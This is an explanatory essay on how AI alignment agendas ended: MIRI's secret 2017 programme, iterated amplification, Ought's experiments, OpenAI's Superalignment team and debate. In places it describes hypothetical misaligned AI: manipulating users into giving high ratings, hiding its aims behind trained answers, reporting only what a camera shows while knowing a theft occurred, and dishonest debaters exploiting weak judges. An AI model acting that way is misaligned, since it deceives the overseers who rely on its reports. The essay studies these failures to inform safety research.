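In his 2018 update, Soares disclosed the aims of the new programme but withheld the technical details. Developers build most modern AI by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers in a large network little by little so that its outputs improve. They do not design the resulting mechanism and may not understand it. Soares thought that a powerful system built this way would be too opaque to align. MIRI was therefore looking for a different foundation for systems that optimise, as broadly applicable as gradient descent but transparent from the start. It also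 wanted to find parts of thinking that people could read directly in a machine, without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI. Its third aim was to experiment with deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into software.

Soares also wrote that the team tested its intuitions by writing programs, mostly in Haskell, and used the results to revise them quickly. The ideas came from him, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, who had begun a predecessor of the work about three years earlier. Agent foundations had needed a rare kind of mathematician, but the new programme could use good engineers from many backgrounds. He warned that the new methods would not be able to sort pictures of cats any time soon, and he guessed that most outsiders would see no practical interest in them. He added that within MIRI "none of us expect this research to die soon".

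In the same update, MIRI announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay internal unless somebody decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), MIRI was the first prominent AI research group to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the step seemed useful, if only because it would generate data about its consequences.

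Soares' main reason for keeping research private was that a good theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. If alignment theory was like interval arithmetic, which tracks the error in a computer's calculations without making them faster, he thought MIRI should publish everything. But it might be more like probability theory, which cannot recognise a cat in a picture by itself but was central to discovering methods that can. In that case, publishing it could speed up the development of the systems MIRI feared. Soares thought it very hard to know in advance which kind a new idea would be, so he favoured long delays before publishing.

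He also thought that secrecy helped people think. Researchers at MIRI, including him, reported flinching away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet considered. At closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group, they reported thinking more freely and having wider-ranging discussions. With privacy as the default, they could have an idea first and worry about publishing it later.

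Sharing early work also takes time, and Soares doubted that outsiders would gain much from it. He thought MIRI's current work was at best like Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes on electricity and magnetism, whose content James Clerk Maxwell later expressed in a few equations. Most scientists could wait for the equations instead of reading the notes.

He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get criticism from other scientists, and outsiders would lose the chance to build on its ideas. He still expected research to go faster overall.

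### The announcement of December 2020

By December 2019, MIRI felt that it was making steady progress on the new directions, but the concrete results had been disappointing. A year later, MIRI (2020) reported in a strategy update that its senior staff had become more pessimistic. Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep working mainly on it.

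MIRI stopped the research partly because it was going too slowly. Soares thought alignment research had to finish before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He argued that if a project was moving too slowly, it was better to drop it for one with a real chance of finishing in time. He gave no date for AGI's arrival, so readers could not tell whether they would have stopped too.

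He was unsure of the deeper cause. MIRI might have carried out the work badly, the subject might be very hard, or the theory might be flawed. If MIRI did the work badly, another team could reasonably try the same thing. If the subject is very hard, that team would need more people or time. Only a flaw in the theory could make the approach a dead end, and many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory. Some staff were trying to rescue the project, while others left or moved to different experiments.

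MIRI did not describe the programs it had written, the experiments it had run or the results it had hoped for. It also did not disclose how many people had worked on the project or how much it had cost. So although Soares was unusually frank about the failure and his own uncertainty, other researchers could not use the update to narrow down the three possible causes.

Some readers thought MIRI was giving up on agent foundations. A MIRI employee corrected one of them in an online discussion soon afterwards, saying that MIRI was scaling back the directions it had started in 2017 and was still pursuing agent foundations. The reader replied that he had meant the term broadly, to cover any attempt to understand agency from first principles. The mistake was easy to make because Soares had written in 2018 that the new work attacked the same sort of problem from new angles, and that anyone who was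 not excited by logical induction would probably not care for it.

The December 2020 update also supports the correction. It presents agent foundations separately, among MIRI's public work, and highlights two new frameworks that outsiders could read and criticise. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames treat the division between an agent and its environment as dependent on how we describe a situation. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism covers reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth.

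### A later private project from the inside

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for more promising plans, debating with other researchers and writing up its general views. It continued to support agent foundations and the 2017 directions on a smaller scale. The agent foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it.

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* by Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon (2023) is an online dialogue in which Kwa discusses a private MIRI project he joined in September 2022. Three of his teammates added their own accounts. The project was separate from the 2017 programme, which had already failed, so these accounts are only indirect evidence about that programme. But Soares loosely supervised the project, and its secrecy rules were similar to the programme's.

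The team began by studying the "sharp left turn", the worry that an AI's abilities may carry over to new situations better than its alignment does. It ended up trying to understand idealised forms of goal-directed thinking. Soares met with the team for about four hours a day in one week out of every six. Kwa recalls that for most of the project, the team would examine a problem, find it intractable or irrelevant, and drop it after a few days or months. He felt they learned very little from the problems they dropped.

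Soares kept most of his detailed ideas even from this team, because he thought the ideas were too close to ones that could make AI more capable. What he did share had to stay inside the project unless he approved its release. Team members could publish their own ideas, but because they were trying to absorb Soares' way of thinking, they often couldn't tell which ideas were fully their own. Kwa says this strongly discouraged them from sharing anything.

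His teammates did not all agree with him. Jeremy Gillen, who joined later, thought the secrecy rules were basically reasonable and that he had learned more in six months than at any other time in his life. He still called the project a failure by the standard of solving any part of alignment, and estimated that communication problems with Soares had made it about twice as slow. Peter Barnett thought the team often lost months to work that Soares considered unpromising. Vivek Hebbar was still excited about a direction he had begun that summer. After only skimming the conversation, Soares replied that he had been reluctant to supervise the team from the start and had offered limited attention because Hebbar asked.

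Outsiders have much less information about the 2017 programme itself. Edward Kmett, who has since left, has described working "around the edges", removing obstacles in nearby research to help MIRI's main work go more smoothly. One of Kwa's interviewers had heard former employees complain that they had to build components without knowing their purpose. Kwa had heard similar complaints, but his own team had the opposite problem, since nobody gave it a defined component to build. These reports are second-hand, and they don't establish that secrecy caused the failure.

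### The move to policy and communications

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It now thought that alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. After the release of ChatGPT, politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. It therefore hoped to persuade governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

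This time MIRI published a forecast. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of its researchers estimated when AGI would arrive, and their median estimate was nine years.

Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in a footnote to the announcement. She agreed that MIRI could contribute to policy in the short term, but thought research was its greater strength in the longer run. She wanted more technical work that could support regulation, such as safety standards.

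The agent foundations team left MIRI during 2024, and the Shallow Review listed the agenda as inactive that year. MIRI's year-end update, which is mostly about money and new teams, does not mention the departure (MIRI, 2024). It says MIRI scaled back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 because such research, at MIRI and elsewhere, had gone far too slowly. That is a reason to put money elsewhere, but MIRI did not claim that any theorem was wrong or that agent foundations could never succeed, so "deprioritisation" describes the decision better than "failure".

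In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee speaking personally rather than for MIRI gave a blunter assessment. The employee called agent foundations a clear success for its time and said its ideas had become basic to later discussions of agency. The employee said the "research push of 2020/2021" had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

The dates do not match the 2017–2020 programme, so the employee may have meant something else. But MIRI's updates describe no other large research effort in 2021, when its leaders were searching for plans and cutting back. Its spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020 and fell to $5.4 million in 2022. The employee also described an ambitious project with many people and a speculative idea, which fits the programme that began in 2017. The employee was probably referring to that programme by the date it ended.

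MIRI has kept to its new course. Its research page describes alignment research as "a fairly small part" of its activities. Its 2026 updates include a news and analysis channel called AI StopWatch and a memo on Chinese statements about AI governance. In *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), an interview with the Brazilian magazine Exame, Soares proposed that the United States and China monitor advanced chips as they would nuclear material. None of these revisits what went wrong in 2020.

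### The dispute over secrecy

Soares's 2018 reasons for secrecy still applied after the project failed. If the theory was sound and MIRI had merely carried it out badly, a full report could still help someone build more powerful AI. MIRI also had reason to wait because some staff were trying to rescue the project. A defender of secrecy policies has also argued that organisations should adopt them early, because by the time researchers know they have a dangerous secret, it may be too late to start keeping it.

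Kwa would have done the reverse, working in public until his team produced something impressive and then going private. He thought this could work because the team was unlikely to make a breakthrough all at once. He also reasoned that because the team was stuck, it probably had few dangerous ideas to protect and more to gain from advice. After a year without impressive results, he was less worried about sharing most of its results.

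Kwa also identified a specific harm. Late in the project, the team talked to an outside researcher, who pointed out enough problems with its work that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. The most important problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for the team to expect to make easy discoveries that others had missed. Someone could make this criticism without knowing any dangerous details, but the team heard it only after most of the project was over.

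Other critics have asked for much less than full publication. In the 2025 fundraiser discussion, one potential donor suggested that MIRI could describe its less dangerous projects and give rough facts about the others, such as the hours spent, the type of project and whether it was still active. The employee replied that secrecy was not the main reason MIRI published no complete list of outputs and costs. MIRI wanted the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one in detail, and it accepted that some donors would give elsewhere. That may be a reasonable arrangement with donors, but other researchers had no part in it and are left without information they could use.

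Both sides are partly guessing how likely an idea is to be dangerous when the people who had it could not make it work. MIRI's worry is strongest for the technical core of the 2017 programme, which a more skilled reader might get to work. It is much weaker for staff numbers, abandoned tests and the results MIRI had hoped to see. Soares' concern about time is also weaker for these facts, because a page of them would have taken little time to write.

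### What outsiders could conclude

A newcomer in 2021 could tell that the 2017 research directions were no longer MIRI's main priority, which was useful to know, especially for anyone who had hoped to be hired to work on them. But some staff were still trying to rescue the programme, so it was unclear to the newcomer how much of it was continuing.

It is less clear what repeated work the announcement could have prevented. MIRI had never described its method, so no outside group could deliberately copy it, and a group that reinvented it by accident could not tell that MIRI had already tried it. Outsiders knew only the general aim well enough to avoid it, which was to find a transparent alternative to gradient descent. Many approaches could serve that aim, and the failure of one gives little reason to avoid the rest.

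A simple calculation shows how much the missing details matter. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a chance p that an approach like MIRI's can work, and a chance r that a team like MIRI's would have made it work in three years if so. After hearing only that the team failed, the outsider should lower the first chance to

p(1 − r) / (1 − pr).

If p is 20% and r is 30%, the chance that the approach can work falls only to about 15%. If r is 80%, it falls to about 5%. These numbers are invented. To estimate r, an outsider would need facts that MIRI left out, such as the size of the team, what it tried and how close it came. Without those facts, outsiders also couldn't test Soares' explanation. They couldn't work on the obstacle either, because he had named three possible causes without choosing between them.

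Agent foundations research left outsiders with much more. They can check the proofs about logical induction or try to extend them, whether or not MIRI employs anyone to do so. Gillen's team tried to build a simple model of an agent that could improve its beliefs without changing what its goals meant. The team soon needed the agent to reason about its own future planning. Gillen had unintentionally arrived at the motivation for some of MIRI's earlier work on logical induction and on how agents can reason about smarter successors, and he gained new respect for that work. His experience is weak evidence that the work will lead to safer AI, but later researchers could at least find it and learn from it.

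Kwa was more doubtful about agent foundations, which he thought was progressing too slowly to matter. He compared it to early attempts to explain life from first principles. John von Neumann had reasoned correctly that organisms pass on information in digital form, but biologists needed X-ray images to discover the structure of DNA. Bird Concept and colleagues note that another reader's comment added important context to this comparison and changed Kwa's mind about a similar comparison with physics. His argument is a reason to expect more from experiments, but it doesn't identify a flaw in agent foundations.

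MIRI's pessimism about alignment in general needs separate support. In 2020 its leaders wrote that losing confidence in their own project had not made them any less pessimistic about everyone else's. They have since published many arguments for this view, which outsiders can judge. One commenter on the 2024 strategy thought the evidence was thin, because perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to the core problem, and many of them shared basic assumptions. Similarly, physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein changed the assumptions.

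The private programme's failure can do little to settle this disagreement. People who already agree with MIRI can take it as a sign of how hard alignment is, while those who disagree can blame poor execution, which Soares himself did not rule out.

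## Iterated amplification and Superalignment: endings without a closing report

MIRI publicly announced that its largest project had failed. Nobody has made a similar announcement about iterated amplification, which many people around 2019 considered the most complete agenda in AI safety. Paul Christiano, who developed it at OpenAI, later moved to other methods and explained why in posts and comments spread over several years. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which took up some related ideas, closed in 2024 without publishing an account of what its research had shown.

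### How iterated amplification works

Developers usually train an AI system by showing it good answers or by rating the answers it gives. Both methods fail when a task is too hard for any person to do or judge. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) give the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. Developers could wait to see how real transit systems turn out, but each new result would take ten years. They could also reward something easier to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a capable AI might learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

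In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with help from copies of the model being trained. She asks the copies smaller questions, choosing each in light of the earlier answers, and combines the results into an answer to the original question. The model then learns to give that final answer directly. Copies of the improved model replace the old ones, and the process repeats.

Suppose a city must choose between two transit designs, and the model can so far answer only narrow questions, such as what a similar tunnel cost to build. In the first round, the person takes on mid-sized questions, such as how the designs' total costs compare. She asks three copies of the model about construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, then adds up their answers. She compares usefulness and risks in the same way. After training on many answers like these, the model can compare costs,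 usefulness or risks in one step.

In the second round, the person asks which design is better. One copy compares the costs, another the usefulness and another the risks. Each copy now does alone what took a person and three copies in the first round. The person decides how to weigh a lower cost against worse service for some passengers, then gives a verdict. Because the model also trains on the verdict, it should learn her values along with the facts.

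That verdict depends on nine narrow answers. If every question kept splitting into three, there would be 59,049 answers after ten rounds, but nobody would have to combine more than three at once. The system that Christiano and colleagues built ran all the stages continuously instead of in rounds. It also trained a second model to imitate the person's part, so she had to demonstrate the splitting only some of the time.

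*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) has a compact notation for this. If M is the model, Amp(M) is what a person would answer with M's help. Training pushes M towards Amp(M), but any improvement in M also improves Amp(M), so the model chases a moving target. It would catch up only if

M = Amp(M).

Christiano calls this ideal limit HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person can question copies of herself, each copy can question further copies, and so on without end. Nobody could build this, but researchers could ask whether it would be wise and trustworthy. If so, a model trained to approximate it might be too.

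### What had to be true

Christiano wanted an AI that tries to do what its user wants and leaves people in control. It could make mistakes but should never intend harm. He also wanted it to be about as capable and cheap as the unsafe systems that others might build, so that competition wouldn't push developers towards them. Iterated amplification could produce such an AI only if several conditions held.

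Iterated amplification required hard questions to split into parts that someone could answer without seeing the whole, an idea researchers call factored cognition. The splitting didn't have to be efficient. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that if ten copies working together did even 10% better than one copy, the model would still have something to learn from. But some achievements, such as a sudden mathematical insight, may not split at all.

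Iterated amplification also required a team of well-meaning parts to be well-meaning as a whole, and Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that it would be. He argued that if HCH is far more intelligent than a person, the extra intelligence must come from the way the copies interact. An interaction powerful enough to give the whole system abilities that no copy has might also give it aims that none of them has.

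The training step also had to avoid introducing bad aims. A model might learn to give the team's answers while having different aims. Christiano hoped the team could catch this, because a person with many copies of the current model should understand more than the single model she is training.

Finally, errors had to stay rare as the number of parts grew. Suppose each of the 59,049 narrow answers has a one in 1,000 chance of being badly wrong, and a single bad one spoils the result. Then failure is almost certain. If three copies answer each question and the majority wins, the chance of at least one bad answer falls to about 16%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that copies make mistakes independently. Copies of one model would often share a weakness, so a question that fooled one might fool all three. Christiano proposed to defend against this by showing each copy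 very little information, hoping that only long and complicated inputs could corrupt it.

The 2018 experiments tested the training loop but none of these assumptions about people. Christiano and colleagues used five mathematical puzzles. In one, the model saw a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to work out where an item would end up after as many as 63 shuffles. A question about 12 shuffles can be split into two questions about six, first where the item is after six shuffles and then where an item in that position goes after six more. Once the model can answer questions about six shuffles, two of its answers can be combined to answer a question about 12. Once the model has learned to answer questions about 12 directly, the same method works for 24.

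The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program did the splitting in place of a person. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments did not show whether people can split up interesting questions about the real world.

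### Ought's experiments with people

Ought, a nonprofit research group, tested this from September to November 2018 with a relay in which each player spent ten minutes on a programming problem, then passed notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The groups solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One player recalled opening a ten-page document full of earlier attempts, with no clear next step. In a few cases, players spent the whole ten minutes reading.

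An organiser later wrote that the relay supported few conclusions about factored cognition, because the trouble might have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software. LessWrong's *Ought* page dates the write-up to July 2020, about 20 months after the relay ended. At the end of 2018, Ought also had research notes that it did not plan to tidy up soon, though it offered to share them with anyone interested (Ought, 2018).

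In March 2019 Ought switched from having people build answers in small pieces to having them judge answers in small pieces. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. Building an answer to any interesting question also took an enormous number of pieces. And if experts or AI systems could already produce good answers, people only needed a reliable way to recognise them.

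The new experiments used album reviews from the music site Pitchfork. A judge had to decide which of two answers to a question about a review was right, but could read only 650 characters of text. Two experts had read the whole review, and one was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question produced a new pair of rival answers, which went to a new judge with the same limits. This continued until a judge could decide without asking more questions.

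By October 2019 Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. In an extreme case, 22 participants worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without settling the original question. Ought had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people played, but players mostly found tricks that suited the rules of the game. It decided to have its own staff design the strategies and test them one layer at a time.

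Ought (2020) reported the first such test in January 2020. Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote claims about them, some true and some false. For each claim, one expert built an argument from smaller claims and quotations, and another added quotations that undermined it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, and a claim passed only if the judges accepted every step.

Ought analysed 49 claims, of which 24 were true. Judges who saw a claim without any evidence did no better than chance. With the longest arguments, which had two layers, the method accepted ten of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. Ought had picked the most favourable rules for combining the judges' scores after seeing the data. Under two other sets of rules, only 60% of the accepted claims were true, and overall accuracy was between 55% and 59%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim.

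One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The review called the characters "kids" and "brats" to mean that they were immature adults. The clues to their age were spread through the review, and no short quotation could convey them. This is a direct problem for factored cognition, because the meaning depended on the whole review, which no judge could see. Ought thought that larger arguments, simpler steps and written rebuttals would help, but had not tried them.

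Ought released all the arguments and judgments so that other researchers could check its analysis or continue from it. It also planned more experiments, but the later posts it lists are about forecasting, and then about Elicit, a research assistant that finds and summarises scientific papers. About three years after one of the researchers posted *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), the alignment writer Wei Dai commented to ask whether this had been the final update, what had happened, and what it implied for similar schemes. In September 2025 his question was still the only comment.

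In forum replies now gathered under the title *All of stuhlmueller's Comments + Replies*, Ought's co-founder Andreas Stuhlmüller described Elicit as a bet on splitting tasks into steps that people can understand. When someone asked whether anyone else was still researching factored cognition, he named people at New York University, OpenAI and DeepMind. So he thought work on the idea was continuing, but had moved into a product and to other labs.

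In September 2023, Ought sold its intellectual property to a new company, also called Elicit, and transferred most of its staff there (Ought, 2023). Christiano was one of three board members who made the decision. Ought explained that it changed its organisational form because a company could raise money and grow, which has no bearing on whether people can reason in small pieces.

Ought therefore left data that others can check but no conclusion about whether factored cognition works, and the data can't settle the question. A commenter on its work observed that Ought tended to try things that would support a safety case if they succeeded, not things that would rule out factored cognition if they failed. The experiments used small groups of people and short arguments, while amplification would use enormous numbers of model copies, so a supporter could accept every disappointing result and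 still expect the method to work at scale.

### How Christiano changed his approach

Christiano's doubts predated most of these experiments. In a 2021 online discussion, he recalled that until mid-2017 he had found it plausible that something like iterated amplification would work "without too many big changes". By early 2018 he thought it needed more fundamental ingredients. The paper with the five puzzles came out that October. At about the same time, he introduced a series of posts on amplification, calling the work preliminary and "a research program rather than a worked out solution", but also the most concrete framework available.

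He never hid his doubts, and he said that almost from the start he could tell some story about how the method might fail. But he moved to more practical work in 2016, which slowed his thinking about theory, and he described his later posts as largely catching up in public. A reader in 2019 could have learned the method in detail without realising how far its inventor's confidence had fallen.

Christiano's main example of an obstacle was translation. Suppose a model was trained on a vast amount of text in a language its overseers don't speak. It may translate well because it has learned millions of small patterns. A team who speak only English could in principle learn the language too, by dividing up the text, summarising the patterns in each part and combining the summaries. But he thought the summaries would be too large for the model to memorise and would take too much computation to work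 out again for each new question. The overseers would then lack patterns the model had learned, and couldn't reliably check its translations.

He also came to think that amplification could not use arbitrarily large trees of questions, because of a problem similar to one researchers had found with debate, a related proposal in which two AI systems argue before a judge. But in 2021 he conceded that nobody had written up very clean arguments against amplification, and that it wasn't obvious the approach could not work.

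His next proposal, imitative generalisation, tried to get round the translation problem. Instead of training a model on people's answers, developers would search for a set of notes, z, that people could use. For translation, the notes might be a dictionary and a grammar. The best notes are those that make

log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

as large as possible. P(z) is how plausible people find the notes before seeing any data. The sum measures how well people would predict each known outcome yᵢ from its input xᵢ with the notes in hand. People could then use the notes to answer new questions for which nobody has the right answer. Because the notes might be far too long for anyone to read, people would still need something like amplification to consult them.

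Christiano saw this as continuous with iterated amplification and dependent on similar assumptions. It did not cover every case either, so he turned to the cases that looked hardest. In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he had founded, published a report on one of them, eliciting latent knowledge, which is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows. In the report's main example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief could put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The AI might know that the diamond is gone, yet learn to tell people only what they would conclude from the camera.

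Christiano may therefore have seen nothing to announce. He kept the aim and many of the methods, and repeatedly replaced the part that had failed, much as Lakatos expected adherents of a research programme to do. Deprioritisation fits this case best of the endings described earlier, with some of the work continuing under new names.

Newcomers found this hard to follow. One reader reached the 2018 introduction through a list of advice on starting alignment research, enjoyed the first few articles, then noticed how old they were. After finding a 2021 article that seemed to describe a different approach, the reader asked whether anyone was still pursuing iterated amplification. Christiano replied that it was still a plausible way to train very capable systems, listed its limits and pointed to the posts that explained them. His answer was good, but he gave it only in a comment, after the reader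 asked. Another commenter said he would ask Christiano how best to update the series.

More experienced outsiders could misread the record too. In 2023 one wrote that interest in amplification and debate seemed to have waned outside OpenAI, and suspected that the published problem with debate had made people pessimistic. A member of OpenAI's team replied that the work was continuing, but that many of the people involved didn't post much on the forums the outsider was reading. Christiano thought that neither method would scale indefinitely without major new ideas, in large part because of that problem, but he doubted that it had influenced most people's choice of what to work on. If the main researchers had published a short account of their reasons, the outsider would not have needed to guess why posts had declined.

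### Ideas that survived under other names

In the same discussion, Christiano wrote that splitting up tasks had become a core part of the default approach to alignment at all the major AI laboratories. His main regret was that trying this with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had been premature. He thought the work suited laboratories better than outside researchers because it benefits greatly from large models.

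Recursive reward modelling is the method closest to iterated amplification that laboratories adopted. It grew out of an agenda that Leike, Krueger and colleagues set out at DeepMind in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). In ordinary reward modelling, people judge what an AI does, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the AI is trained to score well with that model. In the recursive version, according to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), people alone supply the feedback for the first system, and each trained system then helps them supervise its successor on harder tasks.

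The two methods differ in what the helpers do. If a city used iterated amplification to plan a bus network, the helpers would contribute to the plan, and the model would learn to produce the plan the team reached. With recursive reward modelling, the model could propose a network by any method, even one that no person could follow, and the helpers would check the proposal or its results for problems. Christiano thought this could avoid some of amplification's limits, because the model can use knowledge its overseers lack. But a group of weaker systems must then keep a stronger one in check, and failure could be catastrophic. He preferred not to rely on this kind of oversight in his own research, though he thought it might work until AI had already transformed the world.

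Model-written critiques apply the same idea on a smaller scale. In 2022 OpenAI trained language models to point out flaws in summaries, and people who read the critiques found more flaws than people who didn't. William Saunders, who had led Ought's machine learning projects, was one of the researchers. In 2023 the member of OpenAI's team quoted above said that models had not been good enough to do much beyond writing critiques, and that few people wanted to run more toy tasks or experiments with only human participants. This plausibly explains the gap after Ought's last experiment and suggests that researchers were waiting for better models rather than giving up.

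Another part of Christiano's programme survived without amplification. He had proposed building approval-directed agents, which take whatever action their overseer would approve of instead of pursuing a long-term goal. Such an agent should not seize power, since its overseer would object. Amplification was meant to provide an overseer clever enough to understand what the agent was doing. In 2026 a writer who had always doubted that amplification would work restated the case for approval-directed agents to readers who shared those doubts. One commenter worried that a large group of AI systems might come to seek one another's approval instead of people's.

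It is less clear whether modern reasoning models belong on this list. These models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. When OpenAI's o1 showed how much this could help, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) asked whether it was "the revenge of factored cognition". Reasoning models do resemble factored cognition in that they work through a hard problem in pieces. But one model sees all the pieces, and developers can train it on whether the final answer is correct. Christiano's safety argument depended on a person deciding how to combine the parts, so the success of reasoning models is evidence that working in steps is useful, but much weaker evidence that it is safe.

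### OpenAI's Superalignment team

Jan Leike brought recursive reward modelling from DeepMind to OpenAI, where he led the alignment team. In July 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, began jointly leading a larger effort. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of working out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI pledged to the effort a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then.

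The team planned to hand part of the problem to an automated alignment researcher with roughly human ability, which it would build and then run with vast amounts of computing power, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment*. It also planned to train deliberately misaligned models to test whether its methods would detect them. Sutskever and Leike said in a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2023) that they expected their priorities to "evolve substantially".

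Much of this work predated the new team. Leike's earlier team had already worked on training AI with human feedback, using AI to help human judges, and building AI systems that do alignment research, and most of its members joined the new team, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The main additions were the deadline and the promised computing power.

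OpenAI's promise of "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" was ambiguous. SiliconANGLE took it to mean a fifth of all the compute OpenAI would have in those four years, which would be far more than a fifth of what it had already secured if its supply grew. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units in 2023 and doubled its supply every year. If the team received 20 units spread evenly over four years, it would get five a year, or about 0.6% of the 800 units available in the fourth year.

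People inside OpenAI didn't know what the promise meant either. One source told Fortune (2024) that nobody had ever told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little until the end. About half a dozen sources said the team never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team drew on the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter.

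In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI dissolved the team, which had existed for about ten months, moving its remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time. His team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and he thought safety had taken second place to new products. In his farewell, Sutskever expressed confidence that OpenAI would build safe AGI and mentioned a new project that mattered to him personally, but made no complaint like Leike's.

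Neither man claimed that the research had reached a dead end. Leike's reasons concern money, people and management, and Fortune's sources support what he said about computing power. Outsiders could learn very little from the closure about whether an automated alignment researcher was a good idea. The team had fallen short of its goal, but it had used less than a quarter of its time and, by these accounts, much less than its promised share of computing power.

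One could reasonably argue that only the team ended. OpenAI had called the team its "chief basic research bet" but had also expected many other teams to contribute, and it could say that they still would. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to continue the same kind of research. At the end of 2024, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* still listed OpenAI's Superalignment programme as a live agenda, with an estimated ten to 50 full-time workers. It named Leike as one of the people behind the programme, months after he had left the company. It also described recursive reward modelling as "supposedly not dead", which suggests that the agenda's status was unclear from public information.

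Whether the Superalignment agenda ended depends on what counts as part of it. OpenAI had promised a dedicated team, a large share of its computing power and a solution by July 2027. The team was gone by May 2024, and Fortune's sources thought the computing power had never arrived. If the agenda consisted of those commitments, it was over. But other people could pursue the same aim and methods without OpenAI's promises.

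Researchers are doing automated alignment research in 2026, including at Anthropic as of August. A final report from Superalignment could have shown them which parts of the plan the team had tested, which had disappointed the team, and which it had never had the computing power to try. Researchers can read the team's published papers, and those at Anthropic can ask Leike, but no public record separates the failures from the experiments nobody ran.

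## Debate: a published obstacle and the work that followed

Debate and iterated amplification came from the same small group at OpenAI in 2018, and by 2020 the same obstacle threatened both. The researchers who encountered it published a detailed description of how it affects debate, and several later papers have tried to overcome it. Nobody explicitly retracted debate or declared it a failure, but the case is still a useful test of whether published reasons help a field, because outsiders could see what was blocking the agenda.

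### How debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having them argue before a human judge. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a set limit. The judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. After training, developers can use the answers without holding the debates.

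Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears one line of argument instead of every possible argument about either place. If Bob's reply is true and Alice has no answer to it, Bob wins.

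The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, telling the truth should be a system's best way to win, because a capable opponent would expose any lie.

Irving and colleagues supported this with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. Let H be a judge who can do only a modest amount of checking. Alice can win a debate on question q if

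∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1,

meaning that she has an opening statement x₁ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₂), she has a further statement x₃, and so on until the judge agrees with her. With perfect play, this game can settle every problem in a class called PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe that this class includes problems far harder than any whose answers the judge could check alone.

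Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge could do this. Suppose Alice overstates the number of primes below 1,048,576. She must also give the number in each half of the range, and at least one of those figures must be wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong figure, Alice divides it again, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check that Alice's figures add up and test whether that one number is prime.

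In a first experiment, two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels of the image. It identified the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The liar had to commit to a false digit in advance. Without that rule, the honest program won 74.4% of the time. Neither program could lie about a pixel, so this was much easier than judging an argument in words.

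### An argument with one hidden flaw

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half contains the wrong figure. Irving and colleagues could assume he does because their theory gave both debaters unlimited computing power, which no real system has.

In December 2020, Christiano and the researcher Beth Barnes described in *Debate update* what can go wrong without that assumption, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. Their example was a very large number whose factors nobody can find, although a quick test proves to both debaters that they exist. The dishonest debater nevertheless argues that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it, so it has none. At least one of those claims is false, but the honest debater cannot tell which without finding a factor.

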